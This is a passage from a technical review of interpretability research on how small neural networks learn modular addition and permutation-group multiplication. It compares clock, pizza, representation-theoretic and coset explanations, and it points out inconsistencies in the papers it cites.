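The pizza algorithm does not fit this scheme neatly. Its logits contain a factor that depends on a − b, but the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) cannot depend on a − b once a + b and c are fixed. Chughtai and colleagues did not encounter this problem in the eight networks they trained on addition modulo 113. The traces explained 93% to 98% of the variance of each network's logits, but would have explained only about 80% for pure pizza logits. Four of the eight networks had no attention and took the two input vectors side by side. Zhong and colleagues also noticed clock-like logits in networks of this design and did not explain them.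 Since logits alone do not identify the algorithm, the eight networks do not settle how to classify the pizza algorithm.

### Evidence from the permutations of five objects

The main test used S<sub>5</sub>, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. Mathematicians regard the groups S<sub>n</sub> as fundamental because every finite group is isomorphic to a subgroup of one. S<sub>5</sub> has six nontrivial irreducible representations: the sign, the standard 4 × 4 matrices, the standard matrices multiplied by the sign, two with 5 × 5 matrices and one with 6 × 6 matrices. The network had 128 hidden neurons and no attention. It trained for 250,000 passes over 40% of the 14,400 pairs of permutations.

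The researchers first compared all 1,728,000 logits with the traces that the algorithm predicts. The correlation was 0.767 for the standard matrices, 0.509 for the sign and zero for the other four. Traces from different irreducible group representations are uncorrelated with each other, so the squares of the correlations add up, and these two account for 84.8% of the variance of the logits. When the researchers kept only this part, the error on unseen pairs fell by 70%. (In the next sentence the paper has the error unchanged after what seems to be the same removal. Either way, the missing 15% did nothing useful.)

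The weights also support this view. An embedding of 120 permutations could vary in 120 independent directions, but this one used only 17, one for each of the 16 entries of the standard matrices and one for the sign. Seven neurons deal only with the sign, 119 deal only with the standard matrices, and two never switch on.

Chughtai and colleagues worked out exactly how the sign neurons multiply. If x and y are the signs of a and b, each either 1 or −1, then four ReLUs give the product:

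$$\max(0,x+y)+\max(0,-x-y)-\max(0,x-y)-\max(0,y-x)=|x+y|-|x-y|=2xy$$

(The paper prints this with four plus signs, which does not give a product, but the output weights it reports have the right signs.) This is XOR again, and it is exact only because x and y each take two values. The researchers did not find the corresponding formula for the standard matrices. They suggest one for entries of 0, 1 and −1, but it needs a constant inside each ReLU, and the hidden layer of the main network had no constants. They did show that the hidden activity contains the finished products, because after a change of axes they could read the matrices ρ(ab) off it with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸.

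Those products make up only a small share of what the neurons do. Among the standard neurons, 39.6% of the variance reflects ρ(a) alone, 37.1% reflects ρ(b) alone, and 11.3% reflects ρ(ab). Finding out which part matters required ablation. The table gives the network's loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the right answer, averaged over pairs. Guessing evenly among 120 answers gives a loss of 4.79.

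| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0000024 |
| Remove ρ(a) and ρ(b) from the hidden activity | unchanged |
| Remove the sign of ab | 0.0009 |
| Remove the standard matrices of ab | 7.55 |
| Replace the neurons by exact entries of ρ(ab) | 0.0000007 |
| Keep only the 6% of the output weights that the account leaves out | 4.80 |

The network discards more than three quarters of its standard neurons' activity and uses only the rest. Without the standard matrices of ab, it does worse than guessing. Removing the sign reduces its performance only slightly, which is consistent with the small example above, where the sign increased the margin of an answer that already had the highest score.

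### Replication on seven groups

The researchers repeated the analysis on seven groups: C<sub>113</sub>, C<sub>118</sub>, the permutations of five and of six objects, A<sub>5</sub> (the 60 even permutations of five objects), and the dihedral groups D<sub>59</sub> and D<sub>61</sub>. A dihedral group D<sub>n</sub> consists of the n rotations and n reflections of a regular polygon with n sides. For each group, they trained four networks without attention and four one-layer transformers, using four random seeds for each architecture, for a total of 56 networks. Averaged over seeds, the group representations in use explained 93% to 100% of the embedding and output weights in every case. Removing these representations from the hidden activity ruined performance in every case.

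Other evidence is less uniform. Traces explain at least 92% of the variance of the logits for the cyclic groups. For the other groups, they explain 84.8% in the main S<sub>5</sub> network and between 25% and 73% in the rest. One of these learned the sign and standard matrices, like the main network, but reached only 59%. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the ReLU layer, which can only approximate a matrix product and lets other terms reach the logits.

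That explanation is plausible, since the ablations show that most networks lose little performance when restricted to their ρ(ab) components. But some networks are exceptions, such as a transformer trained on C<sub>118</sub> whose loss rose from 0.00000016 to 1.01 under this restriction. It must have relied on something that the explanation leaves out. Even a perfect result would not establish that the algorithm's final step is taking a trace. It would show that the neurons supply the answer through quantities built from the entries of ρ(ab), but a network could combine those quantities in other ways. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) gives a rival explanation of networks trained on S<sub>5</sub> and S<sub>6</sub>, in which the networks combine such quantities differently.

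### What changed from seed to seed

To see how the networks differed, Chughtai and colleagues trained the attention-free S<sub>5</sub> network from 50 seeds and recorded which group representations each trained network used. The sign and the standard matrices were the most common. The two five-dimensional representations and the standard matrices multiplied by the sign appeared less often, all three at about the same rate, and the six-dimensional representation never appeared. Most networks used two group representations, but some used more.

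The table gives the eight S<sub>5</sub> networks from the comparison across groups as examples. Each cell lists the group representations in the order the network learned them.

| Seed | Without attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sign, standard × sign, standard, first 5-dimensional | sign, standard × sign |
| 2 | sign, standard | sign, standard × sign |
| 3 | sign, standard, second 5-dimensional | sign, standard |
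| 4 | sign, standard | sign, standard |

The spread is wider on C<sub>113</sub>. The four networks without attention used between 10 and 15 frequencies each, and no frequency occurs in all four. The transformers used three or four, although they have more parameters. One transformer trained on the permutations of six objects solved the task with a single five-dimensional group representation.

The order of learning also varied. In the main S<sub>5</sub> run, the network learned the sign after about 250 passes through the data and the standard matrices after about 50,000. Networks usually learned smaller group representations first, but among those trained on six objects, one learned the standard matrices before a five-dimensional alternative and another learned the two in the opposite order. A different S<sub>5</sub> seed grokked twice. Its error dropped once it had learned the standard matrices,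 levelled off while a five-dimensional group representation formed at around 100,000 passes, and then dropped again. Some networks with few hidden neurons discarded the sign late in training and used the capacity for a larger representation.

Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn simple group representations, meaning those with small matrices. On S<sub>5</sub>, networks would then have learned nothing above four dimensions, the smallest size that can distinguish all 120 permutations, and would have learned the two four-dimensional candidates equally often. Instead, five-dimensional representations were common, and networks learned the standard four-dimensional representation more often than its sign-multiplied version, even though the latter performs better for the same total size of weights. Which representations a network learns is therefore random, but with uneven odds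 that the researchers could not predict.

### Weak universality and the periodic table

The researchers conclude that their results support weak universality and count against strong universality. The common principle is that all the circuits they found belong to one family, with one possible circuit for each irreducible group representation. The complete list is known in advance from mathematics. But changing only the seed changes which of these circuits a network contains.

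How much this counts against strong universality depends on the group. With p = 113, multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant, modulo p, leaves the addition task unchanged and turns any frequency into any other. Random starting weights are therefore equally likely to lead to any frequency, and a critic can fairly say that networks with different frequencies have learned the same thing under different labels. S<sub>5</sub> is a better test because no relabelling of the permutations turns a 4 × 4 matrix into a 5 × 5 one, or the standard matrices into their twin. Networks that use different representations of S<sub>5</sub> therefore store different quantities.

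Chughtai and colleagues still hope for a "periodic table" of universal features, but in a weaker sense than Olah and colleagues, who had tied that image to the strongest form of universality. The features would form a fixed list, like the chemical elements, and each network would contain some of them. Researchers would fill in the list by examining many networks. The main S<sub>5</sub> network, for example, contained only two of the six possible features. As a first step beyond arithmetic, Chughtai and colleagues propose taking a circuit already found in one language model and looking for it in MultiBERTs, a published set of language models that differ only in their seeds.

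The proposal's weakness is that it is hard to know whether the table is complete. Training with fifty seeds never produced the six-dimensional group representation of S<sub>5</sub>, so a table compiled from observation alone would have omitted it. For groups, representation theory, the branch of mathematics that studies these matrices, identifies the missing representations, but nobody has a comparable theory for the features of images or language.

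### Later work on other groups

Theorists have since proved parts of this picture for simplified networks. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs instead of applying a ReLU, as the other networks do. The network is trained on every pair and starts with very small logits. They proved that, for any finite group, each neuron settles with probability one on a single irreducible group representation (together with its mirror image, where the two differ). This matches the clean division of neurons that Chughtai and colleagues had found on S<sub>5</sub>. For groups in which the order of combination does not matter, such as cyclic groups, they also proved that the representation each neuron settles on is uniformly random over the non-trivial options.

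That second result supports the role of chance but also suggests a limit to it. If every neuron draws at random from a fixed list of options, a network with enough neurons will draw every option, and two such networks will contain the same set. In an experiment by He and colleagues with 1,024 neurons on a group of 15 members, every option appeared in nearly equal numbers. The kind of differences that Chughtai and colleagues saw between networks would then require too few neurons to draw every option, or some pressure, such as weight decay, that removes most of the options.

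The order in which networks learn representations may also be less arbitrary than it looked. Marchetti, Kunin, Myers and colleagues proved in *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) that two-layer networks with tiny starting weights learn irreducible group representations one at a time, in an order that depends on the input encoding.

Other teams have described trained networks in terms of cosets instead. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, and it divides the whole group into equal-sized blocks called cosets. In the triangle's group, the identity and the two rotations form a subgroup, which is itself one coset, and the three swaps form the other. McCracken, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, found that the inputs to neurons concentrate on cosets or approximate cosets. McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and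 colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*, found neurons that respond only to cosets in another family of groups, where the task amounts to doing several separate additions modulo the same prime p.

*Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* (2026) found that transformers and networks without attention, when trained on dihedral groups, both learned versions of a single method. Clusters of neurons each narrow the answer down to a class of candidates, and the logits combine the results. The number of clusters needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem. Chughtai and colleagues had earlier trained both kinds of network on dihedral groups and identified a family of circuits, one for each group representation. The later paper treats such variation as different instances of the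 same algorithm.

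## The case that the algorithms are one at the right level of description

McCracken and colleagues accept that clock and pizza circuits differ in their details, but argue that both carry out the same plan, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, a team that includes all five of those researchers, make the stronger claim that the details are largely the same too, because networks with learned attention, the supposed clocks, begin the calculation the same way pizzas do. This claim needs its own evidence, since circuits can share a plan and still differ in their details.

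### Simple neurons

Both arguments start from the input to a single hidden neuron, before the ReLU acts on it. In the first hidden layer, McCracken and colleagues found, this input is nearly always one wave in a plus one wave in b, both with the same frequency f:

$$N(a,b)=\cos\left(\frac{2\pi f a}{p}+\alpha\right)+\cos\left(\frac{2\pi f b}{p}+\beta\right)$$

They call this a simple neuron. The phase shift α determines which value of a the neuron responds to most strongly, and β does the same for b. The neuron's outgoing weights form a third wave, which peaks at the sum of those two values. A neuron that responds most strongly to a = 10 and b = 20 therefore contributes most to the answer 30. The formula does not multiply any term in a by a term in b.

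To compare neurons of different frequencies, the researchers relabel the inputs. Take frequency 15 with p = 59, which occurs in Model A, the published pizza network. (It traces the same circle as frequency 44, in the opposite direction.) Since 15 × 4 = 60, one more than 59, numbers that are 4 apart sit next to each other on the circle. Counting in fours turns the wave of frequency 15 into a wave of frequency 1. In general, the step d is the number for which fd leaves remainder 1 after division by p, and then

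$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi f\,(d x)}{p}\right)=\cos\left(\frac{2\pi x}{p}\right)$$

After relabelling, neurons from Model A, the published clock network Model B and a network without attention look almost the same. The paper's definition has the substitution backwards, and if f and p share a factor, both must be divided by it first.

McCracken and colleagues tested the description by replacing the neurons of trained networks with the fitted waves. They trained ten seeds at each setting in a grid of learning rates and weight-decay strengths, and a setting passed only if all ten networks kept 100% accuracy after the replacement. Much of the grid passed. In transformers with several layers, neurons after the first layer also carried waves in a + b, the quantity that a clock computes, and the replacement failed without those waves.

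Some first-layer neurons fit less well. Neurons in narrow networks also have weaker waves at secondary frequencies, which fade as the layer gets wider. About a quarter of the runs with p = 91 contained "fine-tuning" neurons, which combine several frequencies. In one network the researchers analyzed, deleting a whole group of these neurons hardly changed the accuracy.

### The Chinese Remainder Theorem and approximate cosets

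The Chinese Remainder Theorem splits a modular calculation into smaller ones. Suppose p is 91, which is 7 × 13, and the inputs are 45 and 56. After division by 7 they leave 3 and 0, which add to 3. After division by 13 they leave 6 and 4, which add to 10. The answer c therefore satisfies

$$c\equiv 3 \pmod 7,\qquad c\equiv 10 \pmod{13}$$

where ≡ means that both sides leave the same remainder. The condition on 7 allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the condition on 13 allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, and 45 + 56 = 101 does leave 10 after division by 91. According to the theorem, there is always exactly one such number if the smaller moduli have no common factor. Each list is a coset, so the method finds the answer by intersecting cosets.

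A wave can sort numbers into cosets. With p = 91, a wave of frequency 13 repeats every 7 steps, so its value depends only on the remainder after division by 7. A wave of frequency 7 does the same for 13. A network with just these two frequencies could carry out the Chinese remainder theorem literally, and McCracken and colleagues initially expected networks to do something like this. But the main frequencies in the network they analyzed were 35, 25, 8 and 42. Both 35 and 42 are multiples of 7, so they track the remainder after division by 13. No frequency tracked the remainder after division by 7, and 25 and 8 share no factor with 91. When p is prime, the theorem doesn't help, because there are no smaller moduli to split into.

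The researchers therefore loosened the idea of a coset. An approximate coset is a run of neighbours on a neuron's own circle:

$$\{c-k_1d,\ \ldots,\ c-d,\ c,\ c+d,\ \ldots,\ c+k_2d\}$$

For frequency 15 with p = 59, where the step is 4, one such run around 9 is 1, 5, 9, 13, 17. The neuron responds to these numbers similarly but not identically. The earlier example with p = 11, where the inputs were 2 and 7 and the answer was 9, shows how such sets can single out an answer. At frequency 1, the three highest scores went to 8, 9 and 10, and at frequency 2 they went to 3, 9 and 4. Only 9 is in both sets. The proposed algorithm is a template for doing this on a larger scale. The network uses a small number of random frequencies, its neurons at each frequency mark out approximate cosets that contain the answer, and it combines these cosets.

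"Intersection" is a loose word for the combining step, because a network adds logits. A true intersection excludes any candidate missing from even one set, whereas in a sum the other frequencies can outweigh one that disfavours a candidate. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, describe the process as a majority vote. They trained networks with p = 23 and 512 hidden neurons, which together covered all 11 possible frequencies. They also calculated the exact logits for an idealized version whose neurons square their input. For inputs 2 and 7, the right answer, 9, scores 10.5 on a common scale, 4 and 14 score 4.75, and everything else scores −1. The two false peaks, at twice each input, come from the same dependence on a − b that weakens the pizza algorithm. This account does not require cosets, although each frequency's vote does favour a run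 of neighbours.

### How many frequencies a network needs

McCracken and colleagues model the logit of c as a sum of m waves, cos(2πf(c − a − b)/p), whose frequencies are random. The right answer then scores m. They derive that it beats every wrong answer by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

$$m>\frac{2\ln p-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

For a 50% chance of a lead of about 16% of the top score, this simplifies to m > ln p, where ln p is 4.1 for p = 59 and 4.7 for p = 113. For a 99% chance of the same lead with p = 113, the formula requires nine frequencies.

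The researchers call the result a theorem, but their derivation is heuristic. It replaces each cosine with a parabola, which they acknowledge is a poor approximation away from the peak. For prime p, a standard probability argument gives the same logarithmic growth without this approximation. At a random frequency, a wrong answer's score is the cosine of a random angle, which averages slightly below zero. The chance that the scores from m random frequencies add up to nearly m shrinks exponentially as m grows. Since there are only p − 1 wrong answers to rule out, a number of frequencies proportional to log p is enough.

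The measured counts fit this well. The researchers trained networks without attention for values of p up to 4,999, and both kinds of transformer for values up to 4,013. In all three designs, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve, whether p was prime or composite. But the curve describes only how the count grows, and the count at a given p can vary a good deal. Chughtai and colleagues' attention-free networks used 10 to 15 frequencies with p = 113, far more than the natural logarithm of 113, which is about 4.7.

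One-hot networks with a single hidden layer do not follow the logarithmic pattern. They have no learned embedding, and each hidden neuron has a separate weight for every possible value of a and b. These networks learn about p/2 frequencies, which is all of them. Adding a learned embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues do not know why, and they limit the logarithmic prediction to networks with one of these additions. Learning only a few frequencies therefore cannot be a feature that all networks share.

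The counts also do little to settle the dispute over clocks and pizzas, because logarithmic growth would be expected whether the networks were all clocks, all pizzas or a mixture. The model behind the formula uses the clock's logits, but the argument works for any method that adds up waves of random frequencies.

### Discs and tori

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues address the details more directly. They group all the neurons that share a frequency into a cluster and look at the shape that the cluster's inputs form as a and b vary. With w = 2πf/p, the addition formulas turn a simple neuron into

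$$N(a,b)=\cos\alpha\,\cos wa-\sin\alpha\,\sin wa+\cos\beta\,\cos wb-\sin\beta\,\sin wb$$

Every neuron in the cluster is therefore a weighted sum of the same four coordinates, (cos wa, sin wa, cos wb, sin wb). Two of them place a on a circle, and the other two place b on a second circle. Each pair of points, one from each circle, corresponds to a point on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, so in general the cluster forms a torus.

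If α equals β in every neuron, the coordinates of a and b always get the same weights and only their sums matter:

$$(\cos wa+\cos wb,\ \sin wa+\sin wb)$$

Adding the torus's first coordinate to its third and its second to its fourth gives twice the midpoint that the pizza algorithm uses. The resulting points fill a disc, so the disc is a linear projection of the torus.

The team proved that, under mild conditions on how the phases are distributed, a cluster of simple neurons almost surely takes one of these two forms. The textbook clock takes neither form, because it would need cos(w(a + b)) at this stage, which contains products of the coordinates. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. However, the formula for a simple neuron already excludes such products, so the theorem alone does not show whether trained networks contain clocks,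 which depends on whether their neurons are simple.

The most striking evidence comes from Model B, which Zhong and colleagues had presented as their example of the clock algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined its cluster at frequency 21 and found that two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance and that the points formed a disc. Model A and a network that adds the two input vectors gave the same result. In a network that places the vectors side by side, four directions each accounted for about 25%, as expected for a torus. Model B's neurons were also most active when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the pizza algorithm.

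Nanda and colleagues' original network partly supports this, although its attention heads multiplied a by b at two of the five frequencies. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that a few first-layer neurons in networks with learned attention carry an extra wave in a + b, and they describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. A fairer conclusion is that attention sometimes does part of the multiplying, but nobody has shown a network in which it does all of it.

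### How phases connect the two kinds of logits

The phases also explain how clock-like logits can arise without a clock. Let a neuron have phases φ + ε for a and φ − ε for b. Its input is then

$$2\cos\left(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}+\varepsilon\right)$$

Apply the ReLU, multiply by the outgoing wave cos(wc + 2φ) and add up neurons whose φ is spread evenly round the circle. By the same integral that Yip and colleagues used, the result is proportional to

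$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}+\varepsilon\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

With ε = 0 in every neuron, this is the pizza logit. Neurons with another value of ε are weak on a different set of pairs. If ε is also spread evenly, the factor in front averages 2/π for every pair, which leaves the clock logit. This would account for the clock-like logits that Zhong and colleagues saw, but could not explain, in networks that place the vectors side by side. The two phases can vary independently in such networks, so the networks can produce these logits without first multiplying the inputs.

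This is a strong argument for the third position. On this account, clock and pizza logits lie at opposite ends of a scale, and the spread of ε determines where a network falls on it.

Model B is hard to place on this scale, though. The share of a cluster's variance that lies outside the disc is the average of sin²ε. If that share is below 1%, ε is typically less than 0.1 radians, and the factor still drops by roughly 90% when the inputs are nearly opposite each other. Yet when Zhong and colleagues restricted Model B to three circles, its accuracy did not vary with the difference between the inputs. The few neurons with an extra wave in a + b might compensate for the drop, but nobody has checked.

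### Comparing hundreds of networks

To go beyond single examples, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained many networks with p = 59 and one hidden layer. In the main text they report 703 networks drawn from four designs, but in two appendices they report 703 of each design, which would make 2,812. For every neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activates it most. If a neuron's two phases are equal, this pair lies on the diagonal, where a = b.

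They then compared the designs using the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between distributions that is 0 when the distributions are identical. They also applied it to the two measures Zhong and colleagues had used to separate clocks from pizzas. The distances can be compared within a column but not across columns.

| Designs compared | Where neurons peak | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
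|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Adding and constant attention | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Adding and learned attention | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Side by side and learned attention | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |
| Side by side and constant attention | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Adding and side by side | 0.289 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

(The paper also gives 0.024 for the top left entry, in a figure caption.) The two kinds of transformer are the closest pair in every column, which counts against the view that they run different algorithms.

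All these differences are statistically significant, but the comparison of peaks drew 20,000 points from each distribution, and a sample that large makes even a trivial difference significant. The sizes of the differences are more informative, although nobody has said how large a distance must be to indicate a different algorithm. For the location of the peaks, the gap between the two transformers is about a fifth of the gap between either one and the side-by-side design. For gradient symmetricity, it is more than half as large, and the researchers label it a "very strong difference" in their table.

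They argue that the older measures really detect whether a neuron's two phases are equal. They recomputed gradient symmetricity on all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c instead of a sample of 100. Networks that add the vectors and networks that place them side by side ended up at opposite extremes. Networks with learned attention were spread widely in between, depending on how far their neurons' peaks had moved off the diagonal and how well their frequencies complemented each other. These networks overlapped with those that had constant attention, so neither measure always distinguishes the two. The calculation with ε supports this explanation for distance irrelevance, but it also means that the older measures detect a real property that affects which inputs are hard for the network.

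The researchers' summaries of these results do not quite agree. In the main text, they describe the adding design and both transformers as nearly the same, but in the appendix on the older measures, they conclude that the transformers are "far from vector addition", which is what the adding design does. Another comparison, based on how far each neuron's centre of activity lies from the diagonal, also puts the adding design far from both transformers (0.77 and 0.75) and the transformers close to each other (0.05).

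Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about clocks. Adding the vectors forces the phases to be equal, and constant attention nearly does, so only the networks with learned attention really test the prediction. The comparison of peaks also pools neurons from all networks of a design, so if a minority of the networks with learned attention were clocks, the pooled distribution could still look much like that of the pizzas.

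The training settings also differed, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues copied the networks' designs but penalized large weights far more weakly. Zhong and colleagues claimed that small changes in hyperparameters can lead to different algorithms, so failing to find clocks under other settings does not refute them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' analysis of Model B avoids this problem, but it covers only one network.

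### Counting holes

For networks with up to three layers, the team used Betti numbers, which count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows, in that order. A disc has (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). The team used software to estimate them from the 3,481 points each cluster produces, one for each pair of inputs, with 100 seeds for each kind of network.

In the first layer, the adding design and both transformers mostly gave discs, and the side-by-side design gave tori. From the second layer on, the adding design and the transformers gave discs or circles, while the side-by-side design changed directly from tori to circles. One would expect a circle near the output, since the position of a + b on a circle is the answer. The two transformers again had nearly identical results.

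The software also classified some logits as discs. In every case the researchers checked by hand, the shape was a ring with a hole too small for the software to find. A pure pizza would produce such a ring. With p = 59, its distance factor never reaches zero but falls as low as 0.027, which leaves a hole less than 3% as wide as the ring. The disc classifications are therefore compatible with pizza logits and do not indicate another type of solution.

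From this evidence, the researchers propose that all four designs compute the same map from a torus to a circle and differ only in the intermediate steps. The map takes the points for a and b, each on its own circle, to the point for a + b, as the trigonometric addition formulas do. But this map is modular addition written for numbers on circles, so any network that starts with both inputs on circles and ends with the answer on a circle computes it, whatever its intermediate steps. The shared map therefore shows only that the networks compute the same function, while the dispute is about the intermediate steps.

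Describing the disc as a projection of the torus raises a similar difficulty, because a projection loses information and the torus has holes that the disc lacks. *Interpretation and Geometry of Representations of Group Operations in Neural Networks*, the abstract of a Fields Institute talk on this research, claims that hidden features form equivalent shapes "or projections of" them, which is weaker than claiming that the shapes are equivalent. The two transformers meet the stricter standard, since both produce discs, but the side-by-side networks do not meet it.

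### Is the shared algorithm too general?

A description can always be made broad enough to cover every case, so it matters what the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem rules out. It does rule out some networks. Here is one with four hidden neurons that solves modular addition for any p. Its embedding stores each number as itself, and the neurons compute

$$h_1=\max(0,a+b),\quad h_2=\max(0,a+b-p+1),\quad h_3=\max(0,a+b-p),\quad h_4=1$$

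The combination r = h₁ − p·h₂ + p·h₃ gives the right answer, because it equals a + b when the sum is below p and a + b − p otherwise. The logit 2cr − c² is highest when c = r. With p = 12 and inputs 10 and 3, the first three neurons give 13, 2 and 1, so r = 13 − 24 + 12 = 1. This network adds the inputs and subtracts p if the total is at least p, without using circles, waves or approximate cosets. For p = 2 it reduces to one of the two XOR formulas given earlier. Training could in principle have produced something like it, so finding waves in network after network is a real result.

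However, the description does not rule out a textbook clock. A ReLU neuron that receives a wave in a + b is active when the sum lies in a run of neighbours on the circle, which is an approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the features their algorithm needs. They therefore do not contradict Zhong and colleagues about the circuits, but propose using the word "algorithm" for the strategy of the whole network.

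Their central theorem, that simple neurons are active only on approximate cosets, adds little to the finding that neurons compute waves. A wave is positive on a stretch of its circle, and the definition counts any stretch, even the whole circle, as an approximate coset. The researchers acknowledge that every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem. They reply that the definition is powerful because it matches what networks learn, and say this is why they devoted most of the paper to showing that simple neurons occur. That is a reasonable defence of the experiments, but "approximate coset" is still only a name for the pattern and adds no evidence.

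When p was the composite number 66, networks preferred frequencies that divide the numbers into exact cosets, which McCracken and colleagues call strong evidence for their algorithm. When p was 91, also composite, they found no such preference in 100,000 runs, and they say this led them to define approximate cosets. If their account is flexible enough to fit both a preference and its absence, neither result tests it.

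The researchers also appeal to the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished between what problem a system solves, how it solves it and how the solution is physically realized. They place the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem at the first level, where all networks that add correctly agree automatically. Their result is stronger than this placement suggests, because waves, phases and a limited number of frequencies are facts about how the networks work.

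The description lets someone predict features of a network that nobody has examined yet. Its first-layer neurons will be waves, it will use a handful of frequencies if it has a learned embedding, and its logits will be sums over those frequencies. The description is not enough to predict which frequencies the network uses or whether its logits weaken when the inputs are far apart.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues write in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that both kinds of transformer contain pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like waves in the later layers and the logits. The clock and the pizza would then be successive stages of one calculation. This account fits the experiments better than the claim that the clock does not occur at all.

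Later papers differ in how they describe these algorithms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* cites clock and pizza as multiple solutions to one task, but also credits the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem with unifying all known algorithms for modular addition. In *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), three two-layer transformers trained with p = 53 from different seeds all came to rely on rotations, but the particular rotations differed. The paper treats the transformers as equivalent in function but not identical in structure.

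### Networks with non-circular embeddings

Zhong and colleagues set aside most of their networks because the embeddings did not pass their test for circles. McCracken and colleagues say they have solved this problem. They took the principal components of an embedding with p = 91 and applied a Fourier transform to each one. The first two components had frequency 35, the next two 8, and the two after that 25. Pairs of components gave circles when their frequencies matched and the looping figures when they differed.

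This explains the pictures but not why the networks failed the test. An embedding like the one with p = 91 should pass, because each of its components is close to a pure wave. The failed networks' components may only mix the frequencies of several circles, which would be harmless, or they could reflect neurons that combine several frequencies.

The neuron fits are better evidence that the account extends to these networks. In one experiment, McCracken and colleagues trained 500 networks of each design with p = 59 and kept those that reached full accuracy, whether or not their embeddings looked circular. Single waves described the neurons well, especially in wide layers. If most networks of these designs fail the circularity test, as Zhong and colleagues found, many of the networks in this experiment probably would have failed it too. The direct check would be to replace neurons with fitted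 waves in the networks that Zhong and colleagues rejected.

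## One network, two explanations: group representations against cosets

The clock and pizza algorithms came from networks of different designs, so the networks may have worked differently. But two teams trained networks of the same design in the same way to compose permutations of five objects, and they described different algorithms. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks multiply the matrices of group representations. Stander, Yu, Fan and Biderman, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated that set-up with 128 seeds and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign of a permutation, where the matrix is a single number. On their account, the networks sort permutations into cosets.

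### Sorting permutations

Let X be the set of permutations that move the object at position 1 to position 5. It contains 24 of the 120 permutations, and it is a coset in two ways. Sorting all the permutations by where they move the object at position 1 gives five blocks of 24, the cosets of the subgroup that leaves position 1 alone. Sorting them by which object they move to position 5 also gives five blocks of 24, the cosets of the subgroup that leaves position 5 alone. X is the only block that appears in both sortings.

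To find out whether the product ab lies in X, a network needs only one fact about each input. Since ab means applying b first, the object at position 1 goes to some position l under b, and a then has to move it from l to 5. If k is the position from which a moves an object to 5, ab is in X exactly when k equals l. A single neuron can compare the two. Give the five positions different numbers t₁ to t₅, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and let the neuron compute

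$$h=\max(0,\ t_k-t_l)$$

The difference is zero if ab is in X and nonzero otherwise. Of the 25 combinations of k and l, five give zero, ten give a positive number and ten give a negative one. The ReLU also turns the negative numbers into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to give a positive output for those combinations.

Together, the two neurons are active whenever ab is not in X. Their outgoing weights are lower for answers in X than for other answers, so their activity lowers the scores of answers in X relative to the rest. There are 25 sets like X, one for each combination of starting and final position. The right answer belongs to five of them, and the neurons for those five output zero, so no neurons lower its score in this way. Any wrong answer puts at least two objects in the wrong place, and each misplaced object lowers its score.

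The sign works the same way, with the even permutations as one coset and the odd ones as the other. Stander and colleagues also found neurons that sort permutations by other subgroups, including one with 20 members, and many networks used a mixture.

### The evidence for cosets, and a control

The team checked each neuron against all 156 subgroups of S<sub>5</sub>. For each subgroup, they added up the variance of the neuron's input within the cosets and divided by its total variance. A score of zero means the input is constant on every coset. More than 99.2% of neurons scored below 1 for some subgroup, and the vast majority scored below a millionth. Deleting the neurons that scored 1 or more did not change accuracy in 126 of the 128 networks, though this removed very few neurons. A stricter cut-off of 0.00001 removed 24 of the 128 neurons in the median network, and median accuracy was still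 100%.

Stander and colleagues regarded these findings as only correlational, so they also intervened in the networks. If a neuron works by checking whether two numbers cancel, reversing the sign of both should not hurt performance, but reversing only one should severely reduce it. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should improve performance, because it makes the second neuron unnecessary. Noise that raises the neurons' inputs should do more damage than noise that lowers them, because it activates neurons that should output zero. The results matched all of these predictions.

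In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then repeated the interventions on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the whole group and the identity, so the coset account cannot apply. The table gives mean accuracy and mean loss for both experiments.

| Intervention | S<sub>5</sub>: accuracy | S<sub>5</sub>: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
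|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Swap the embeddings of a and b | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
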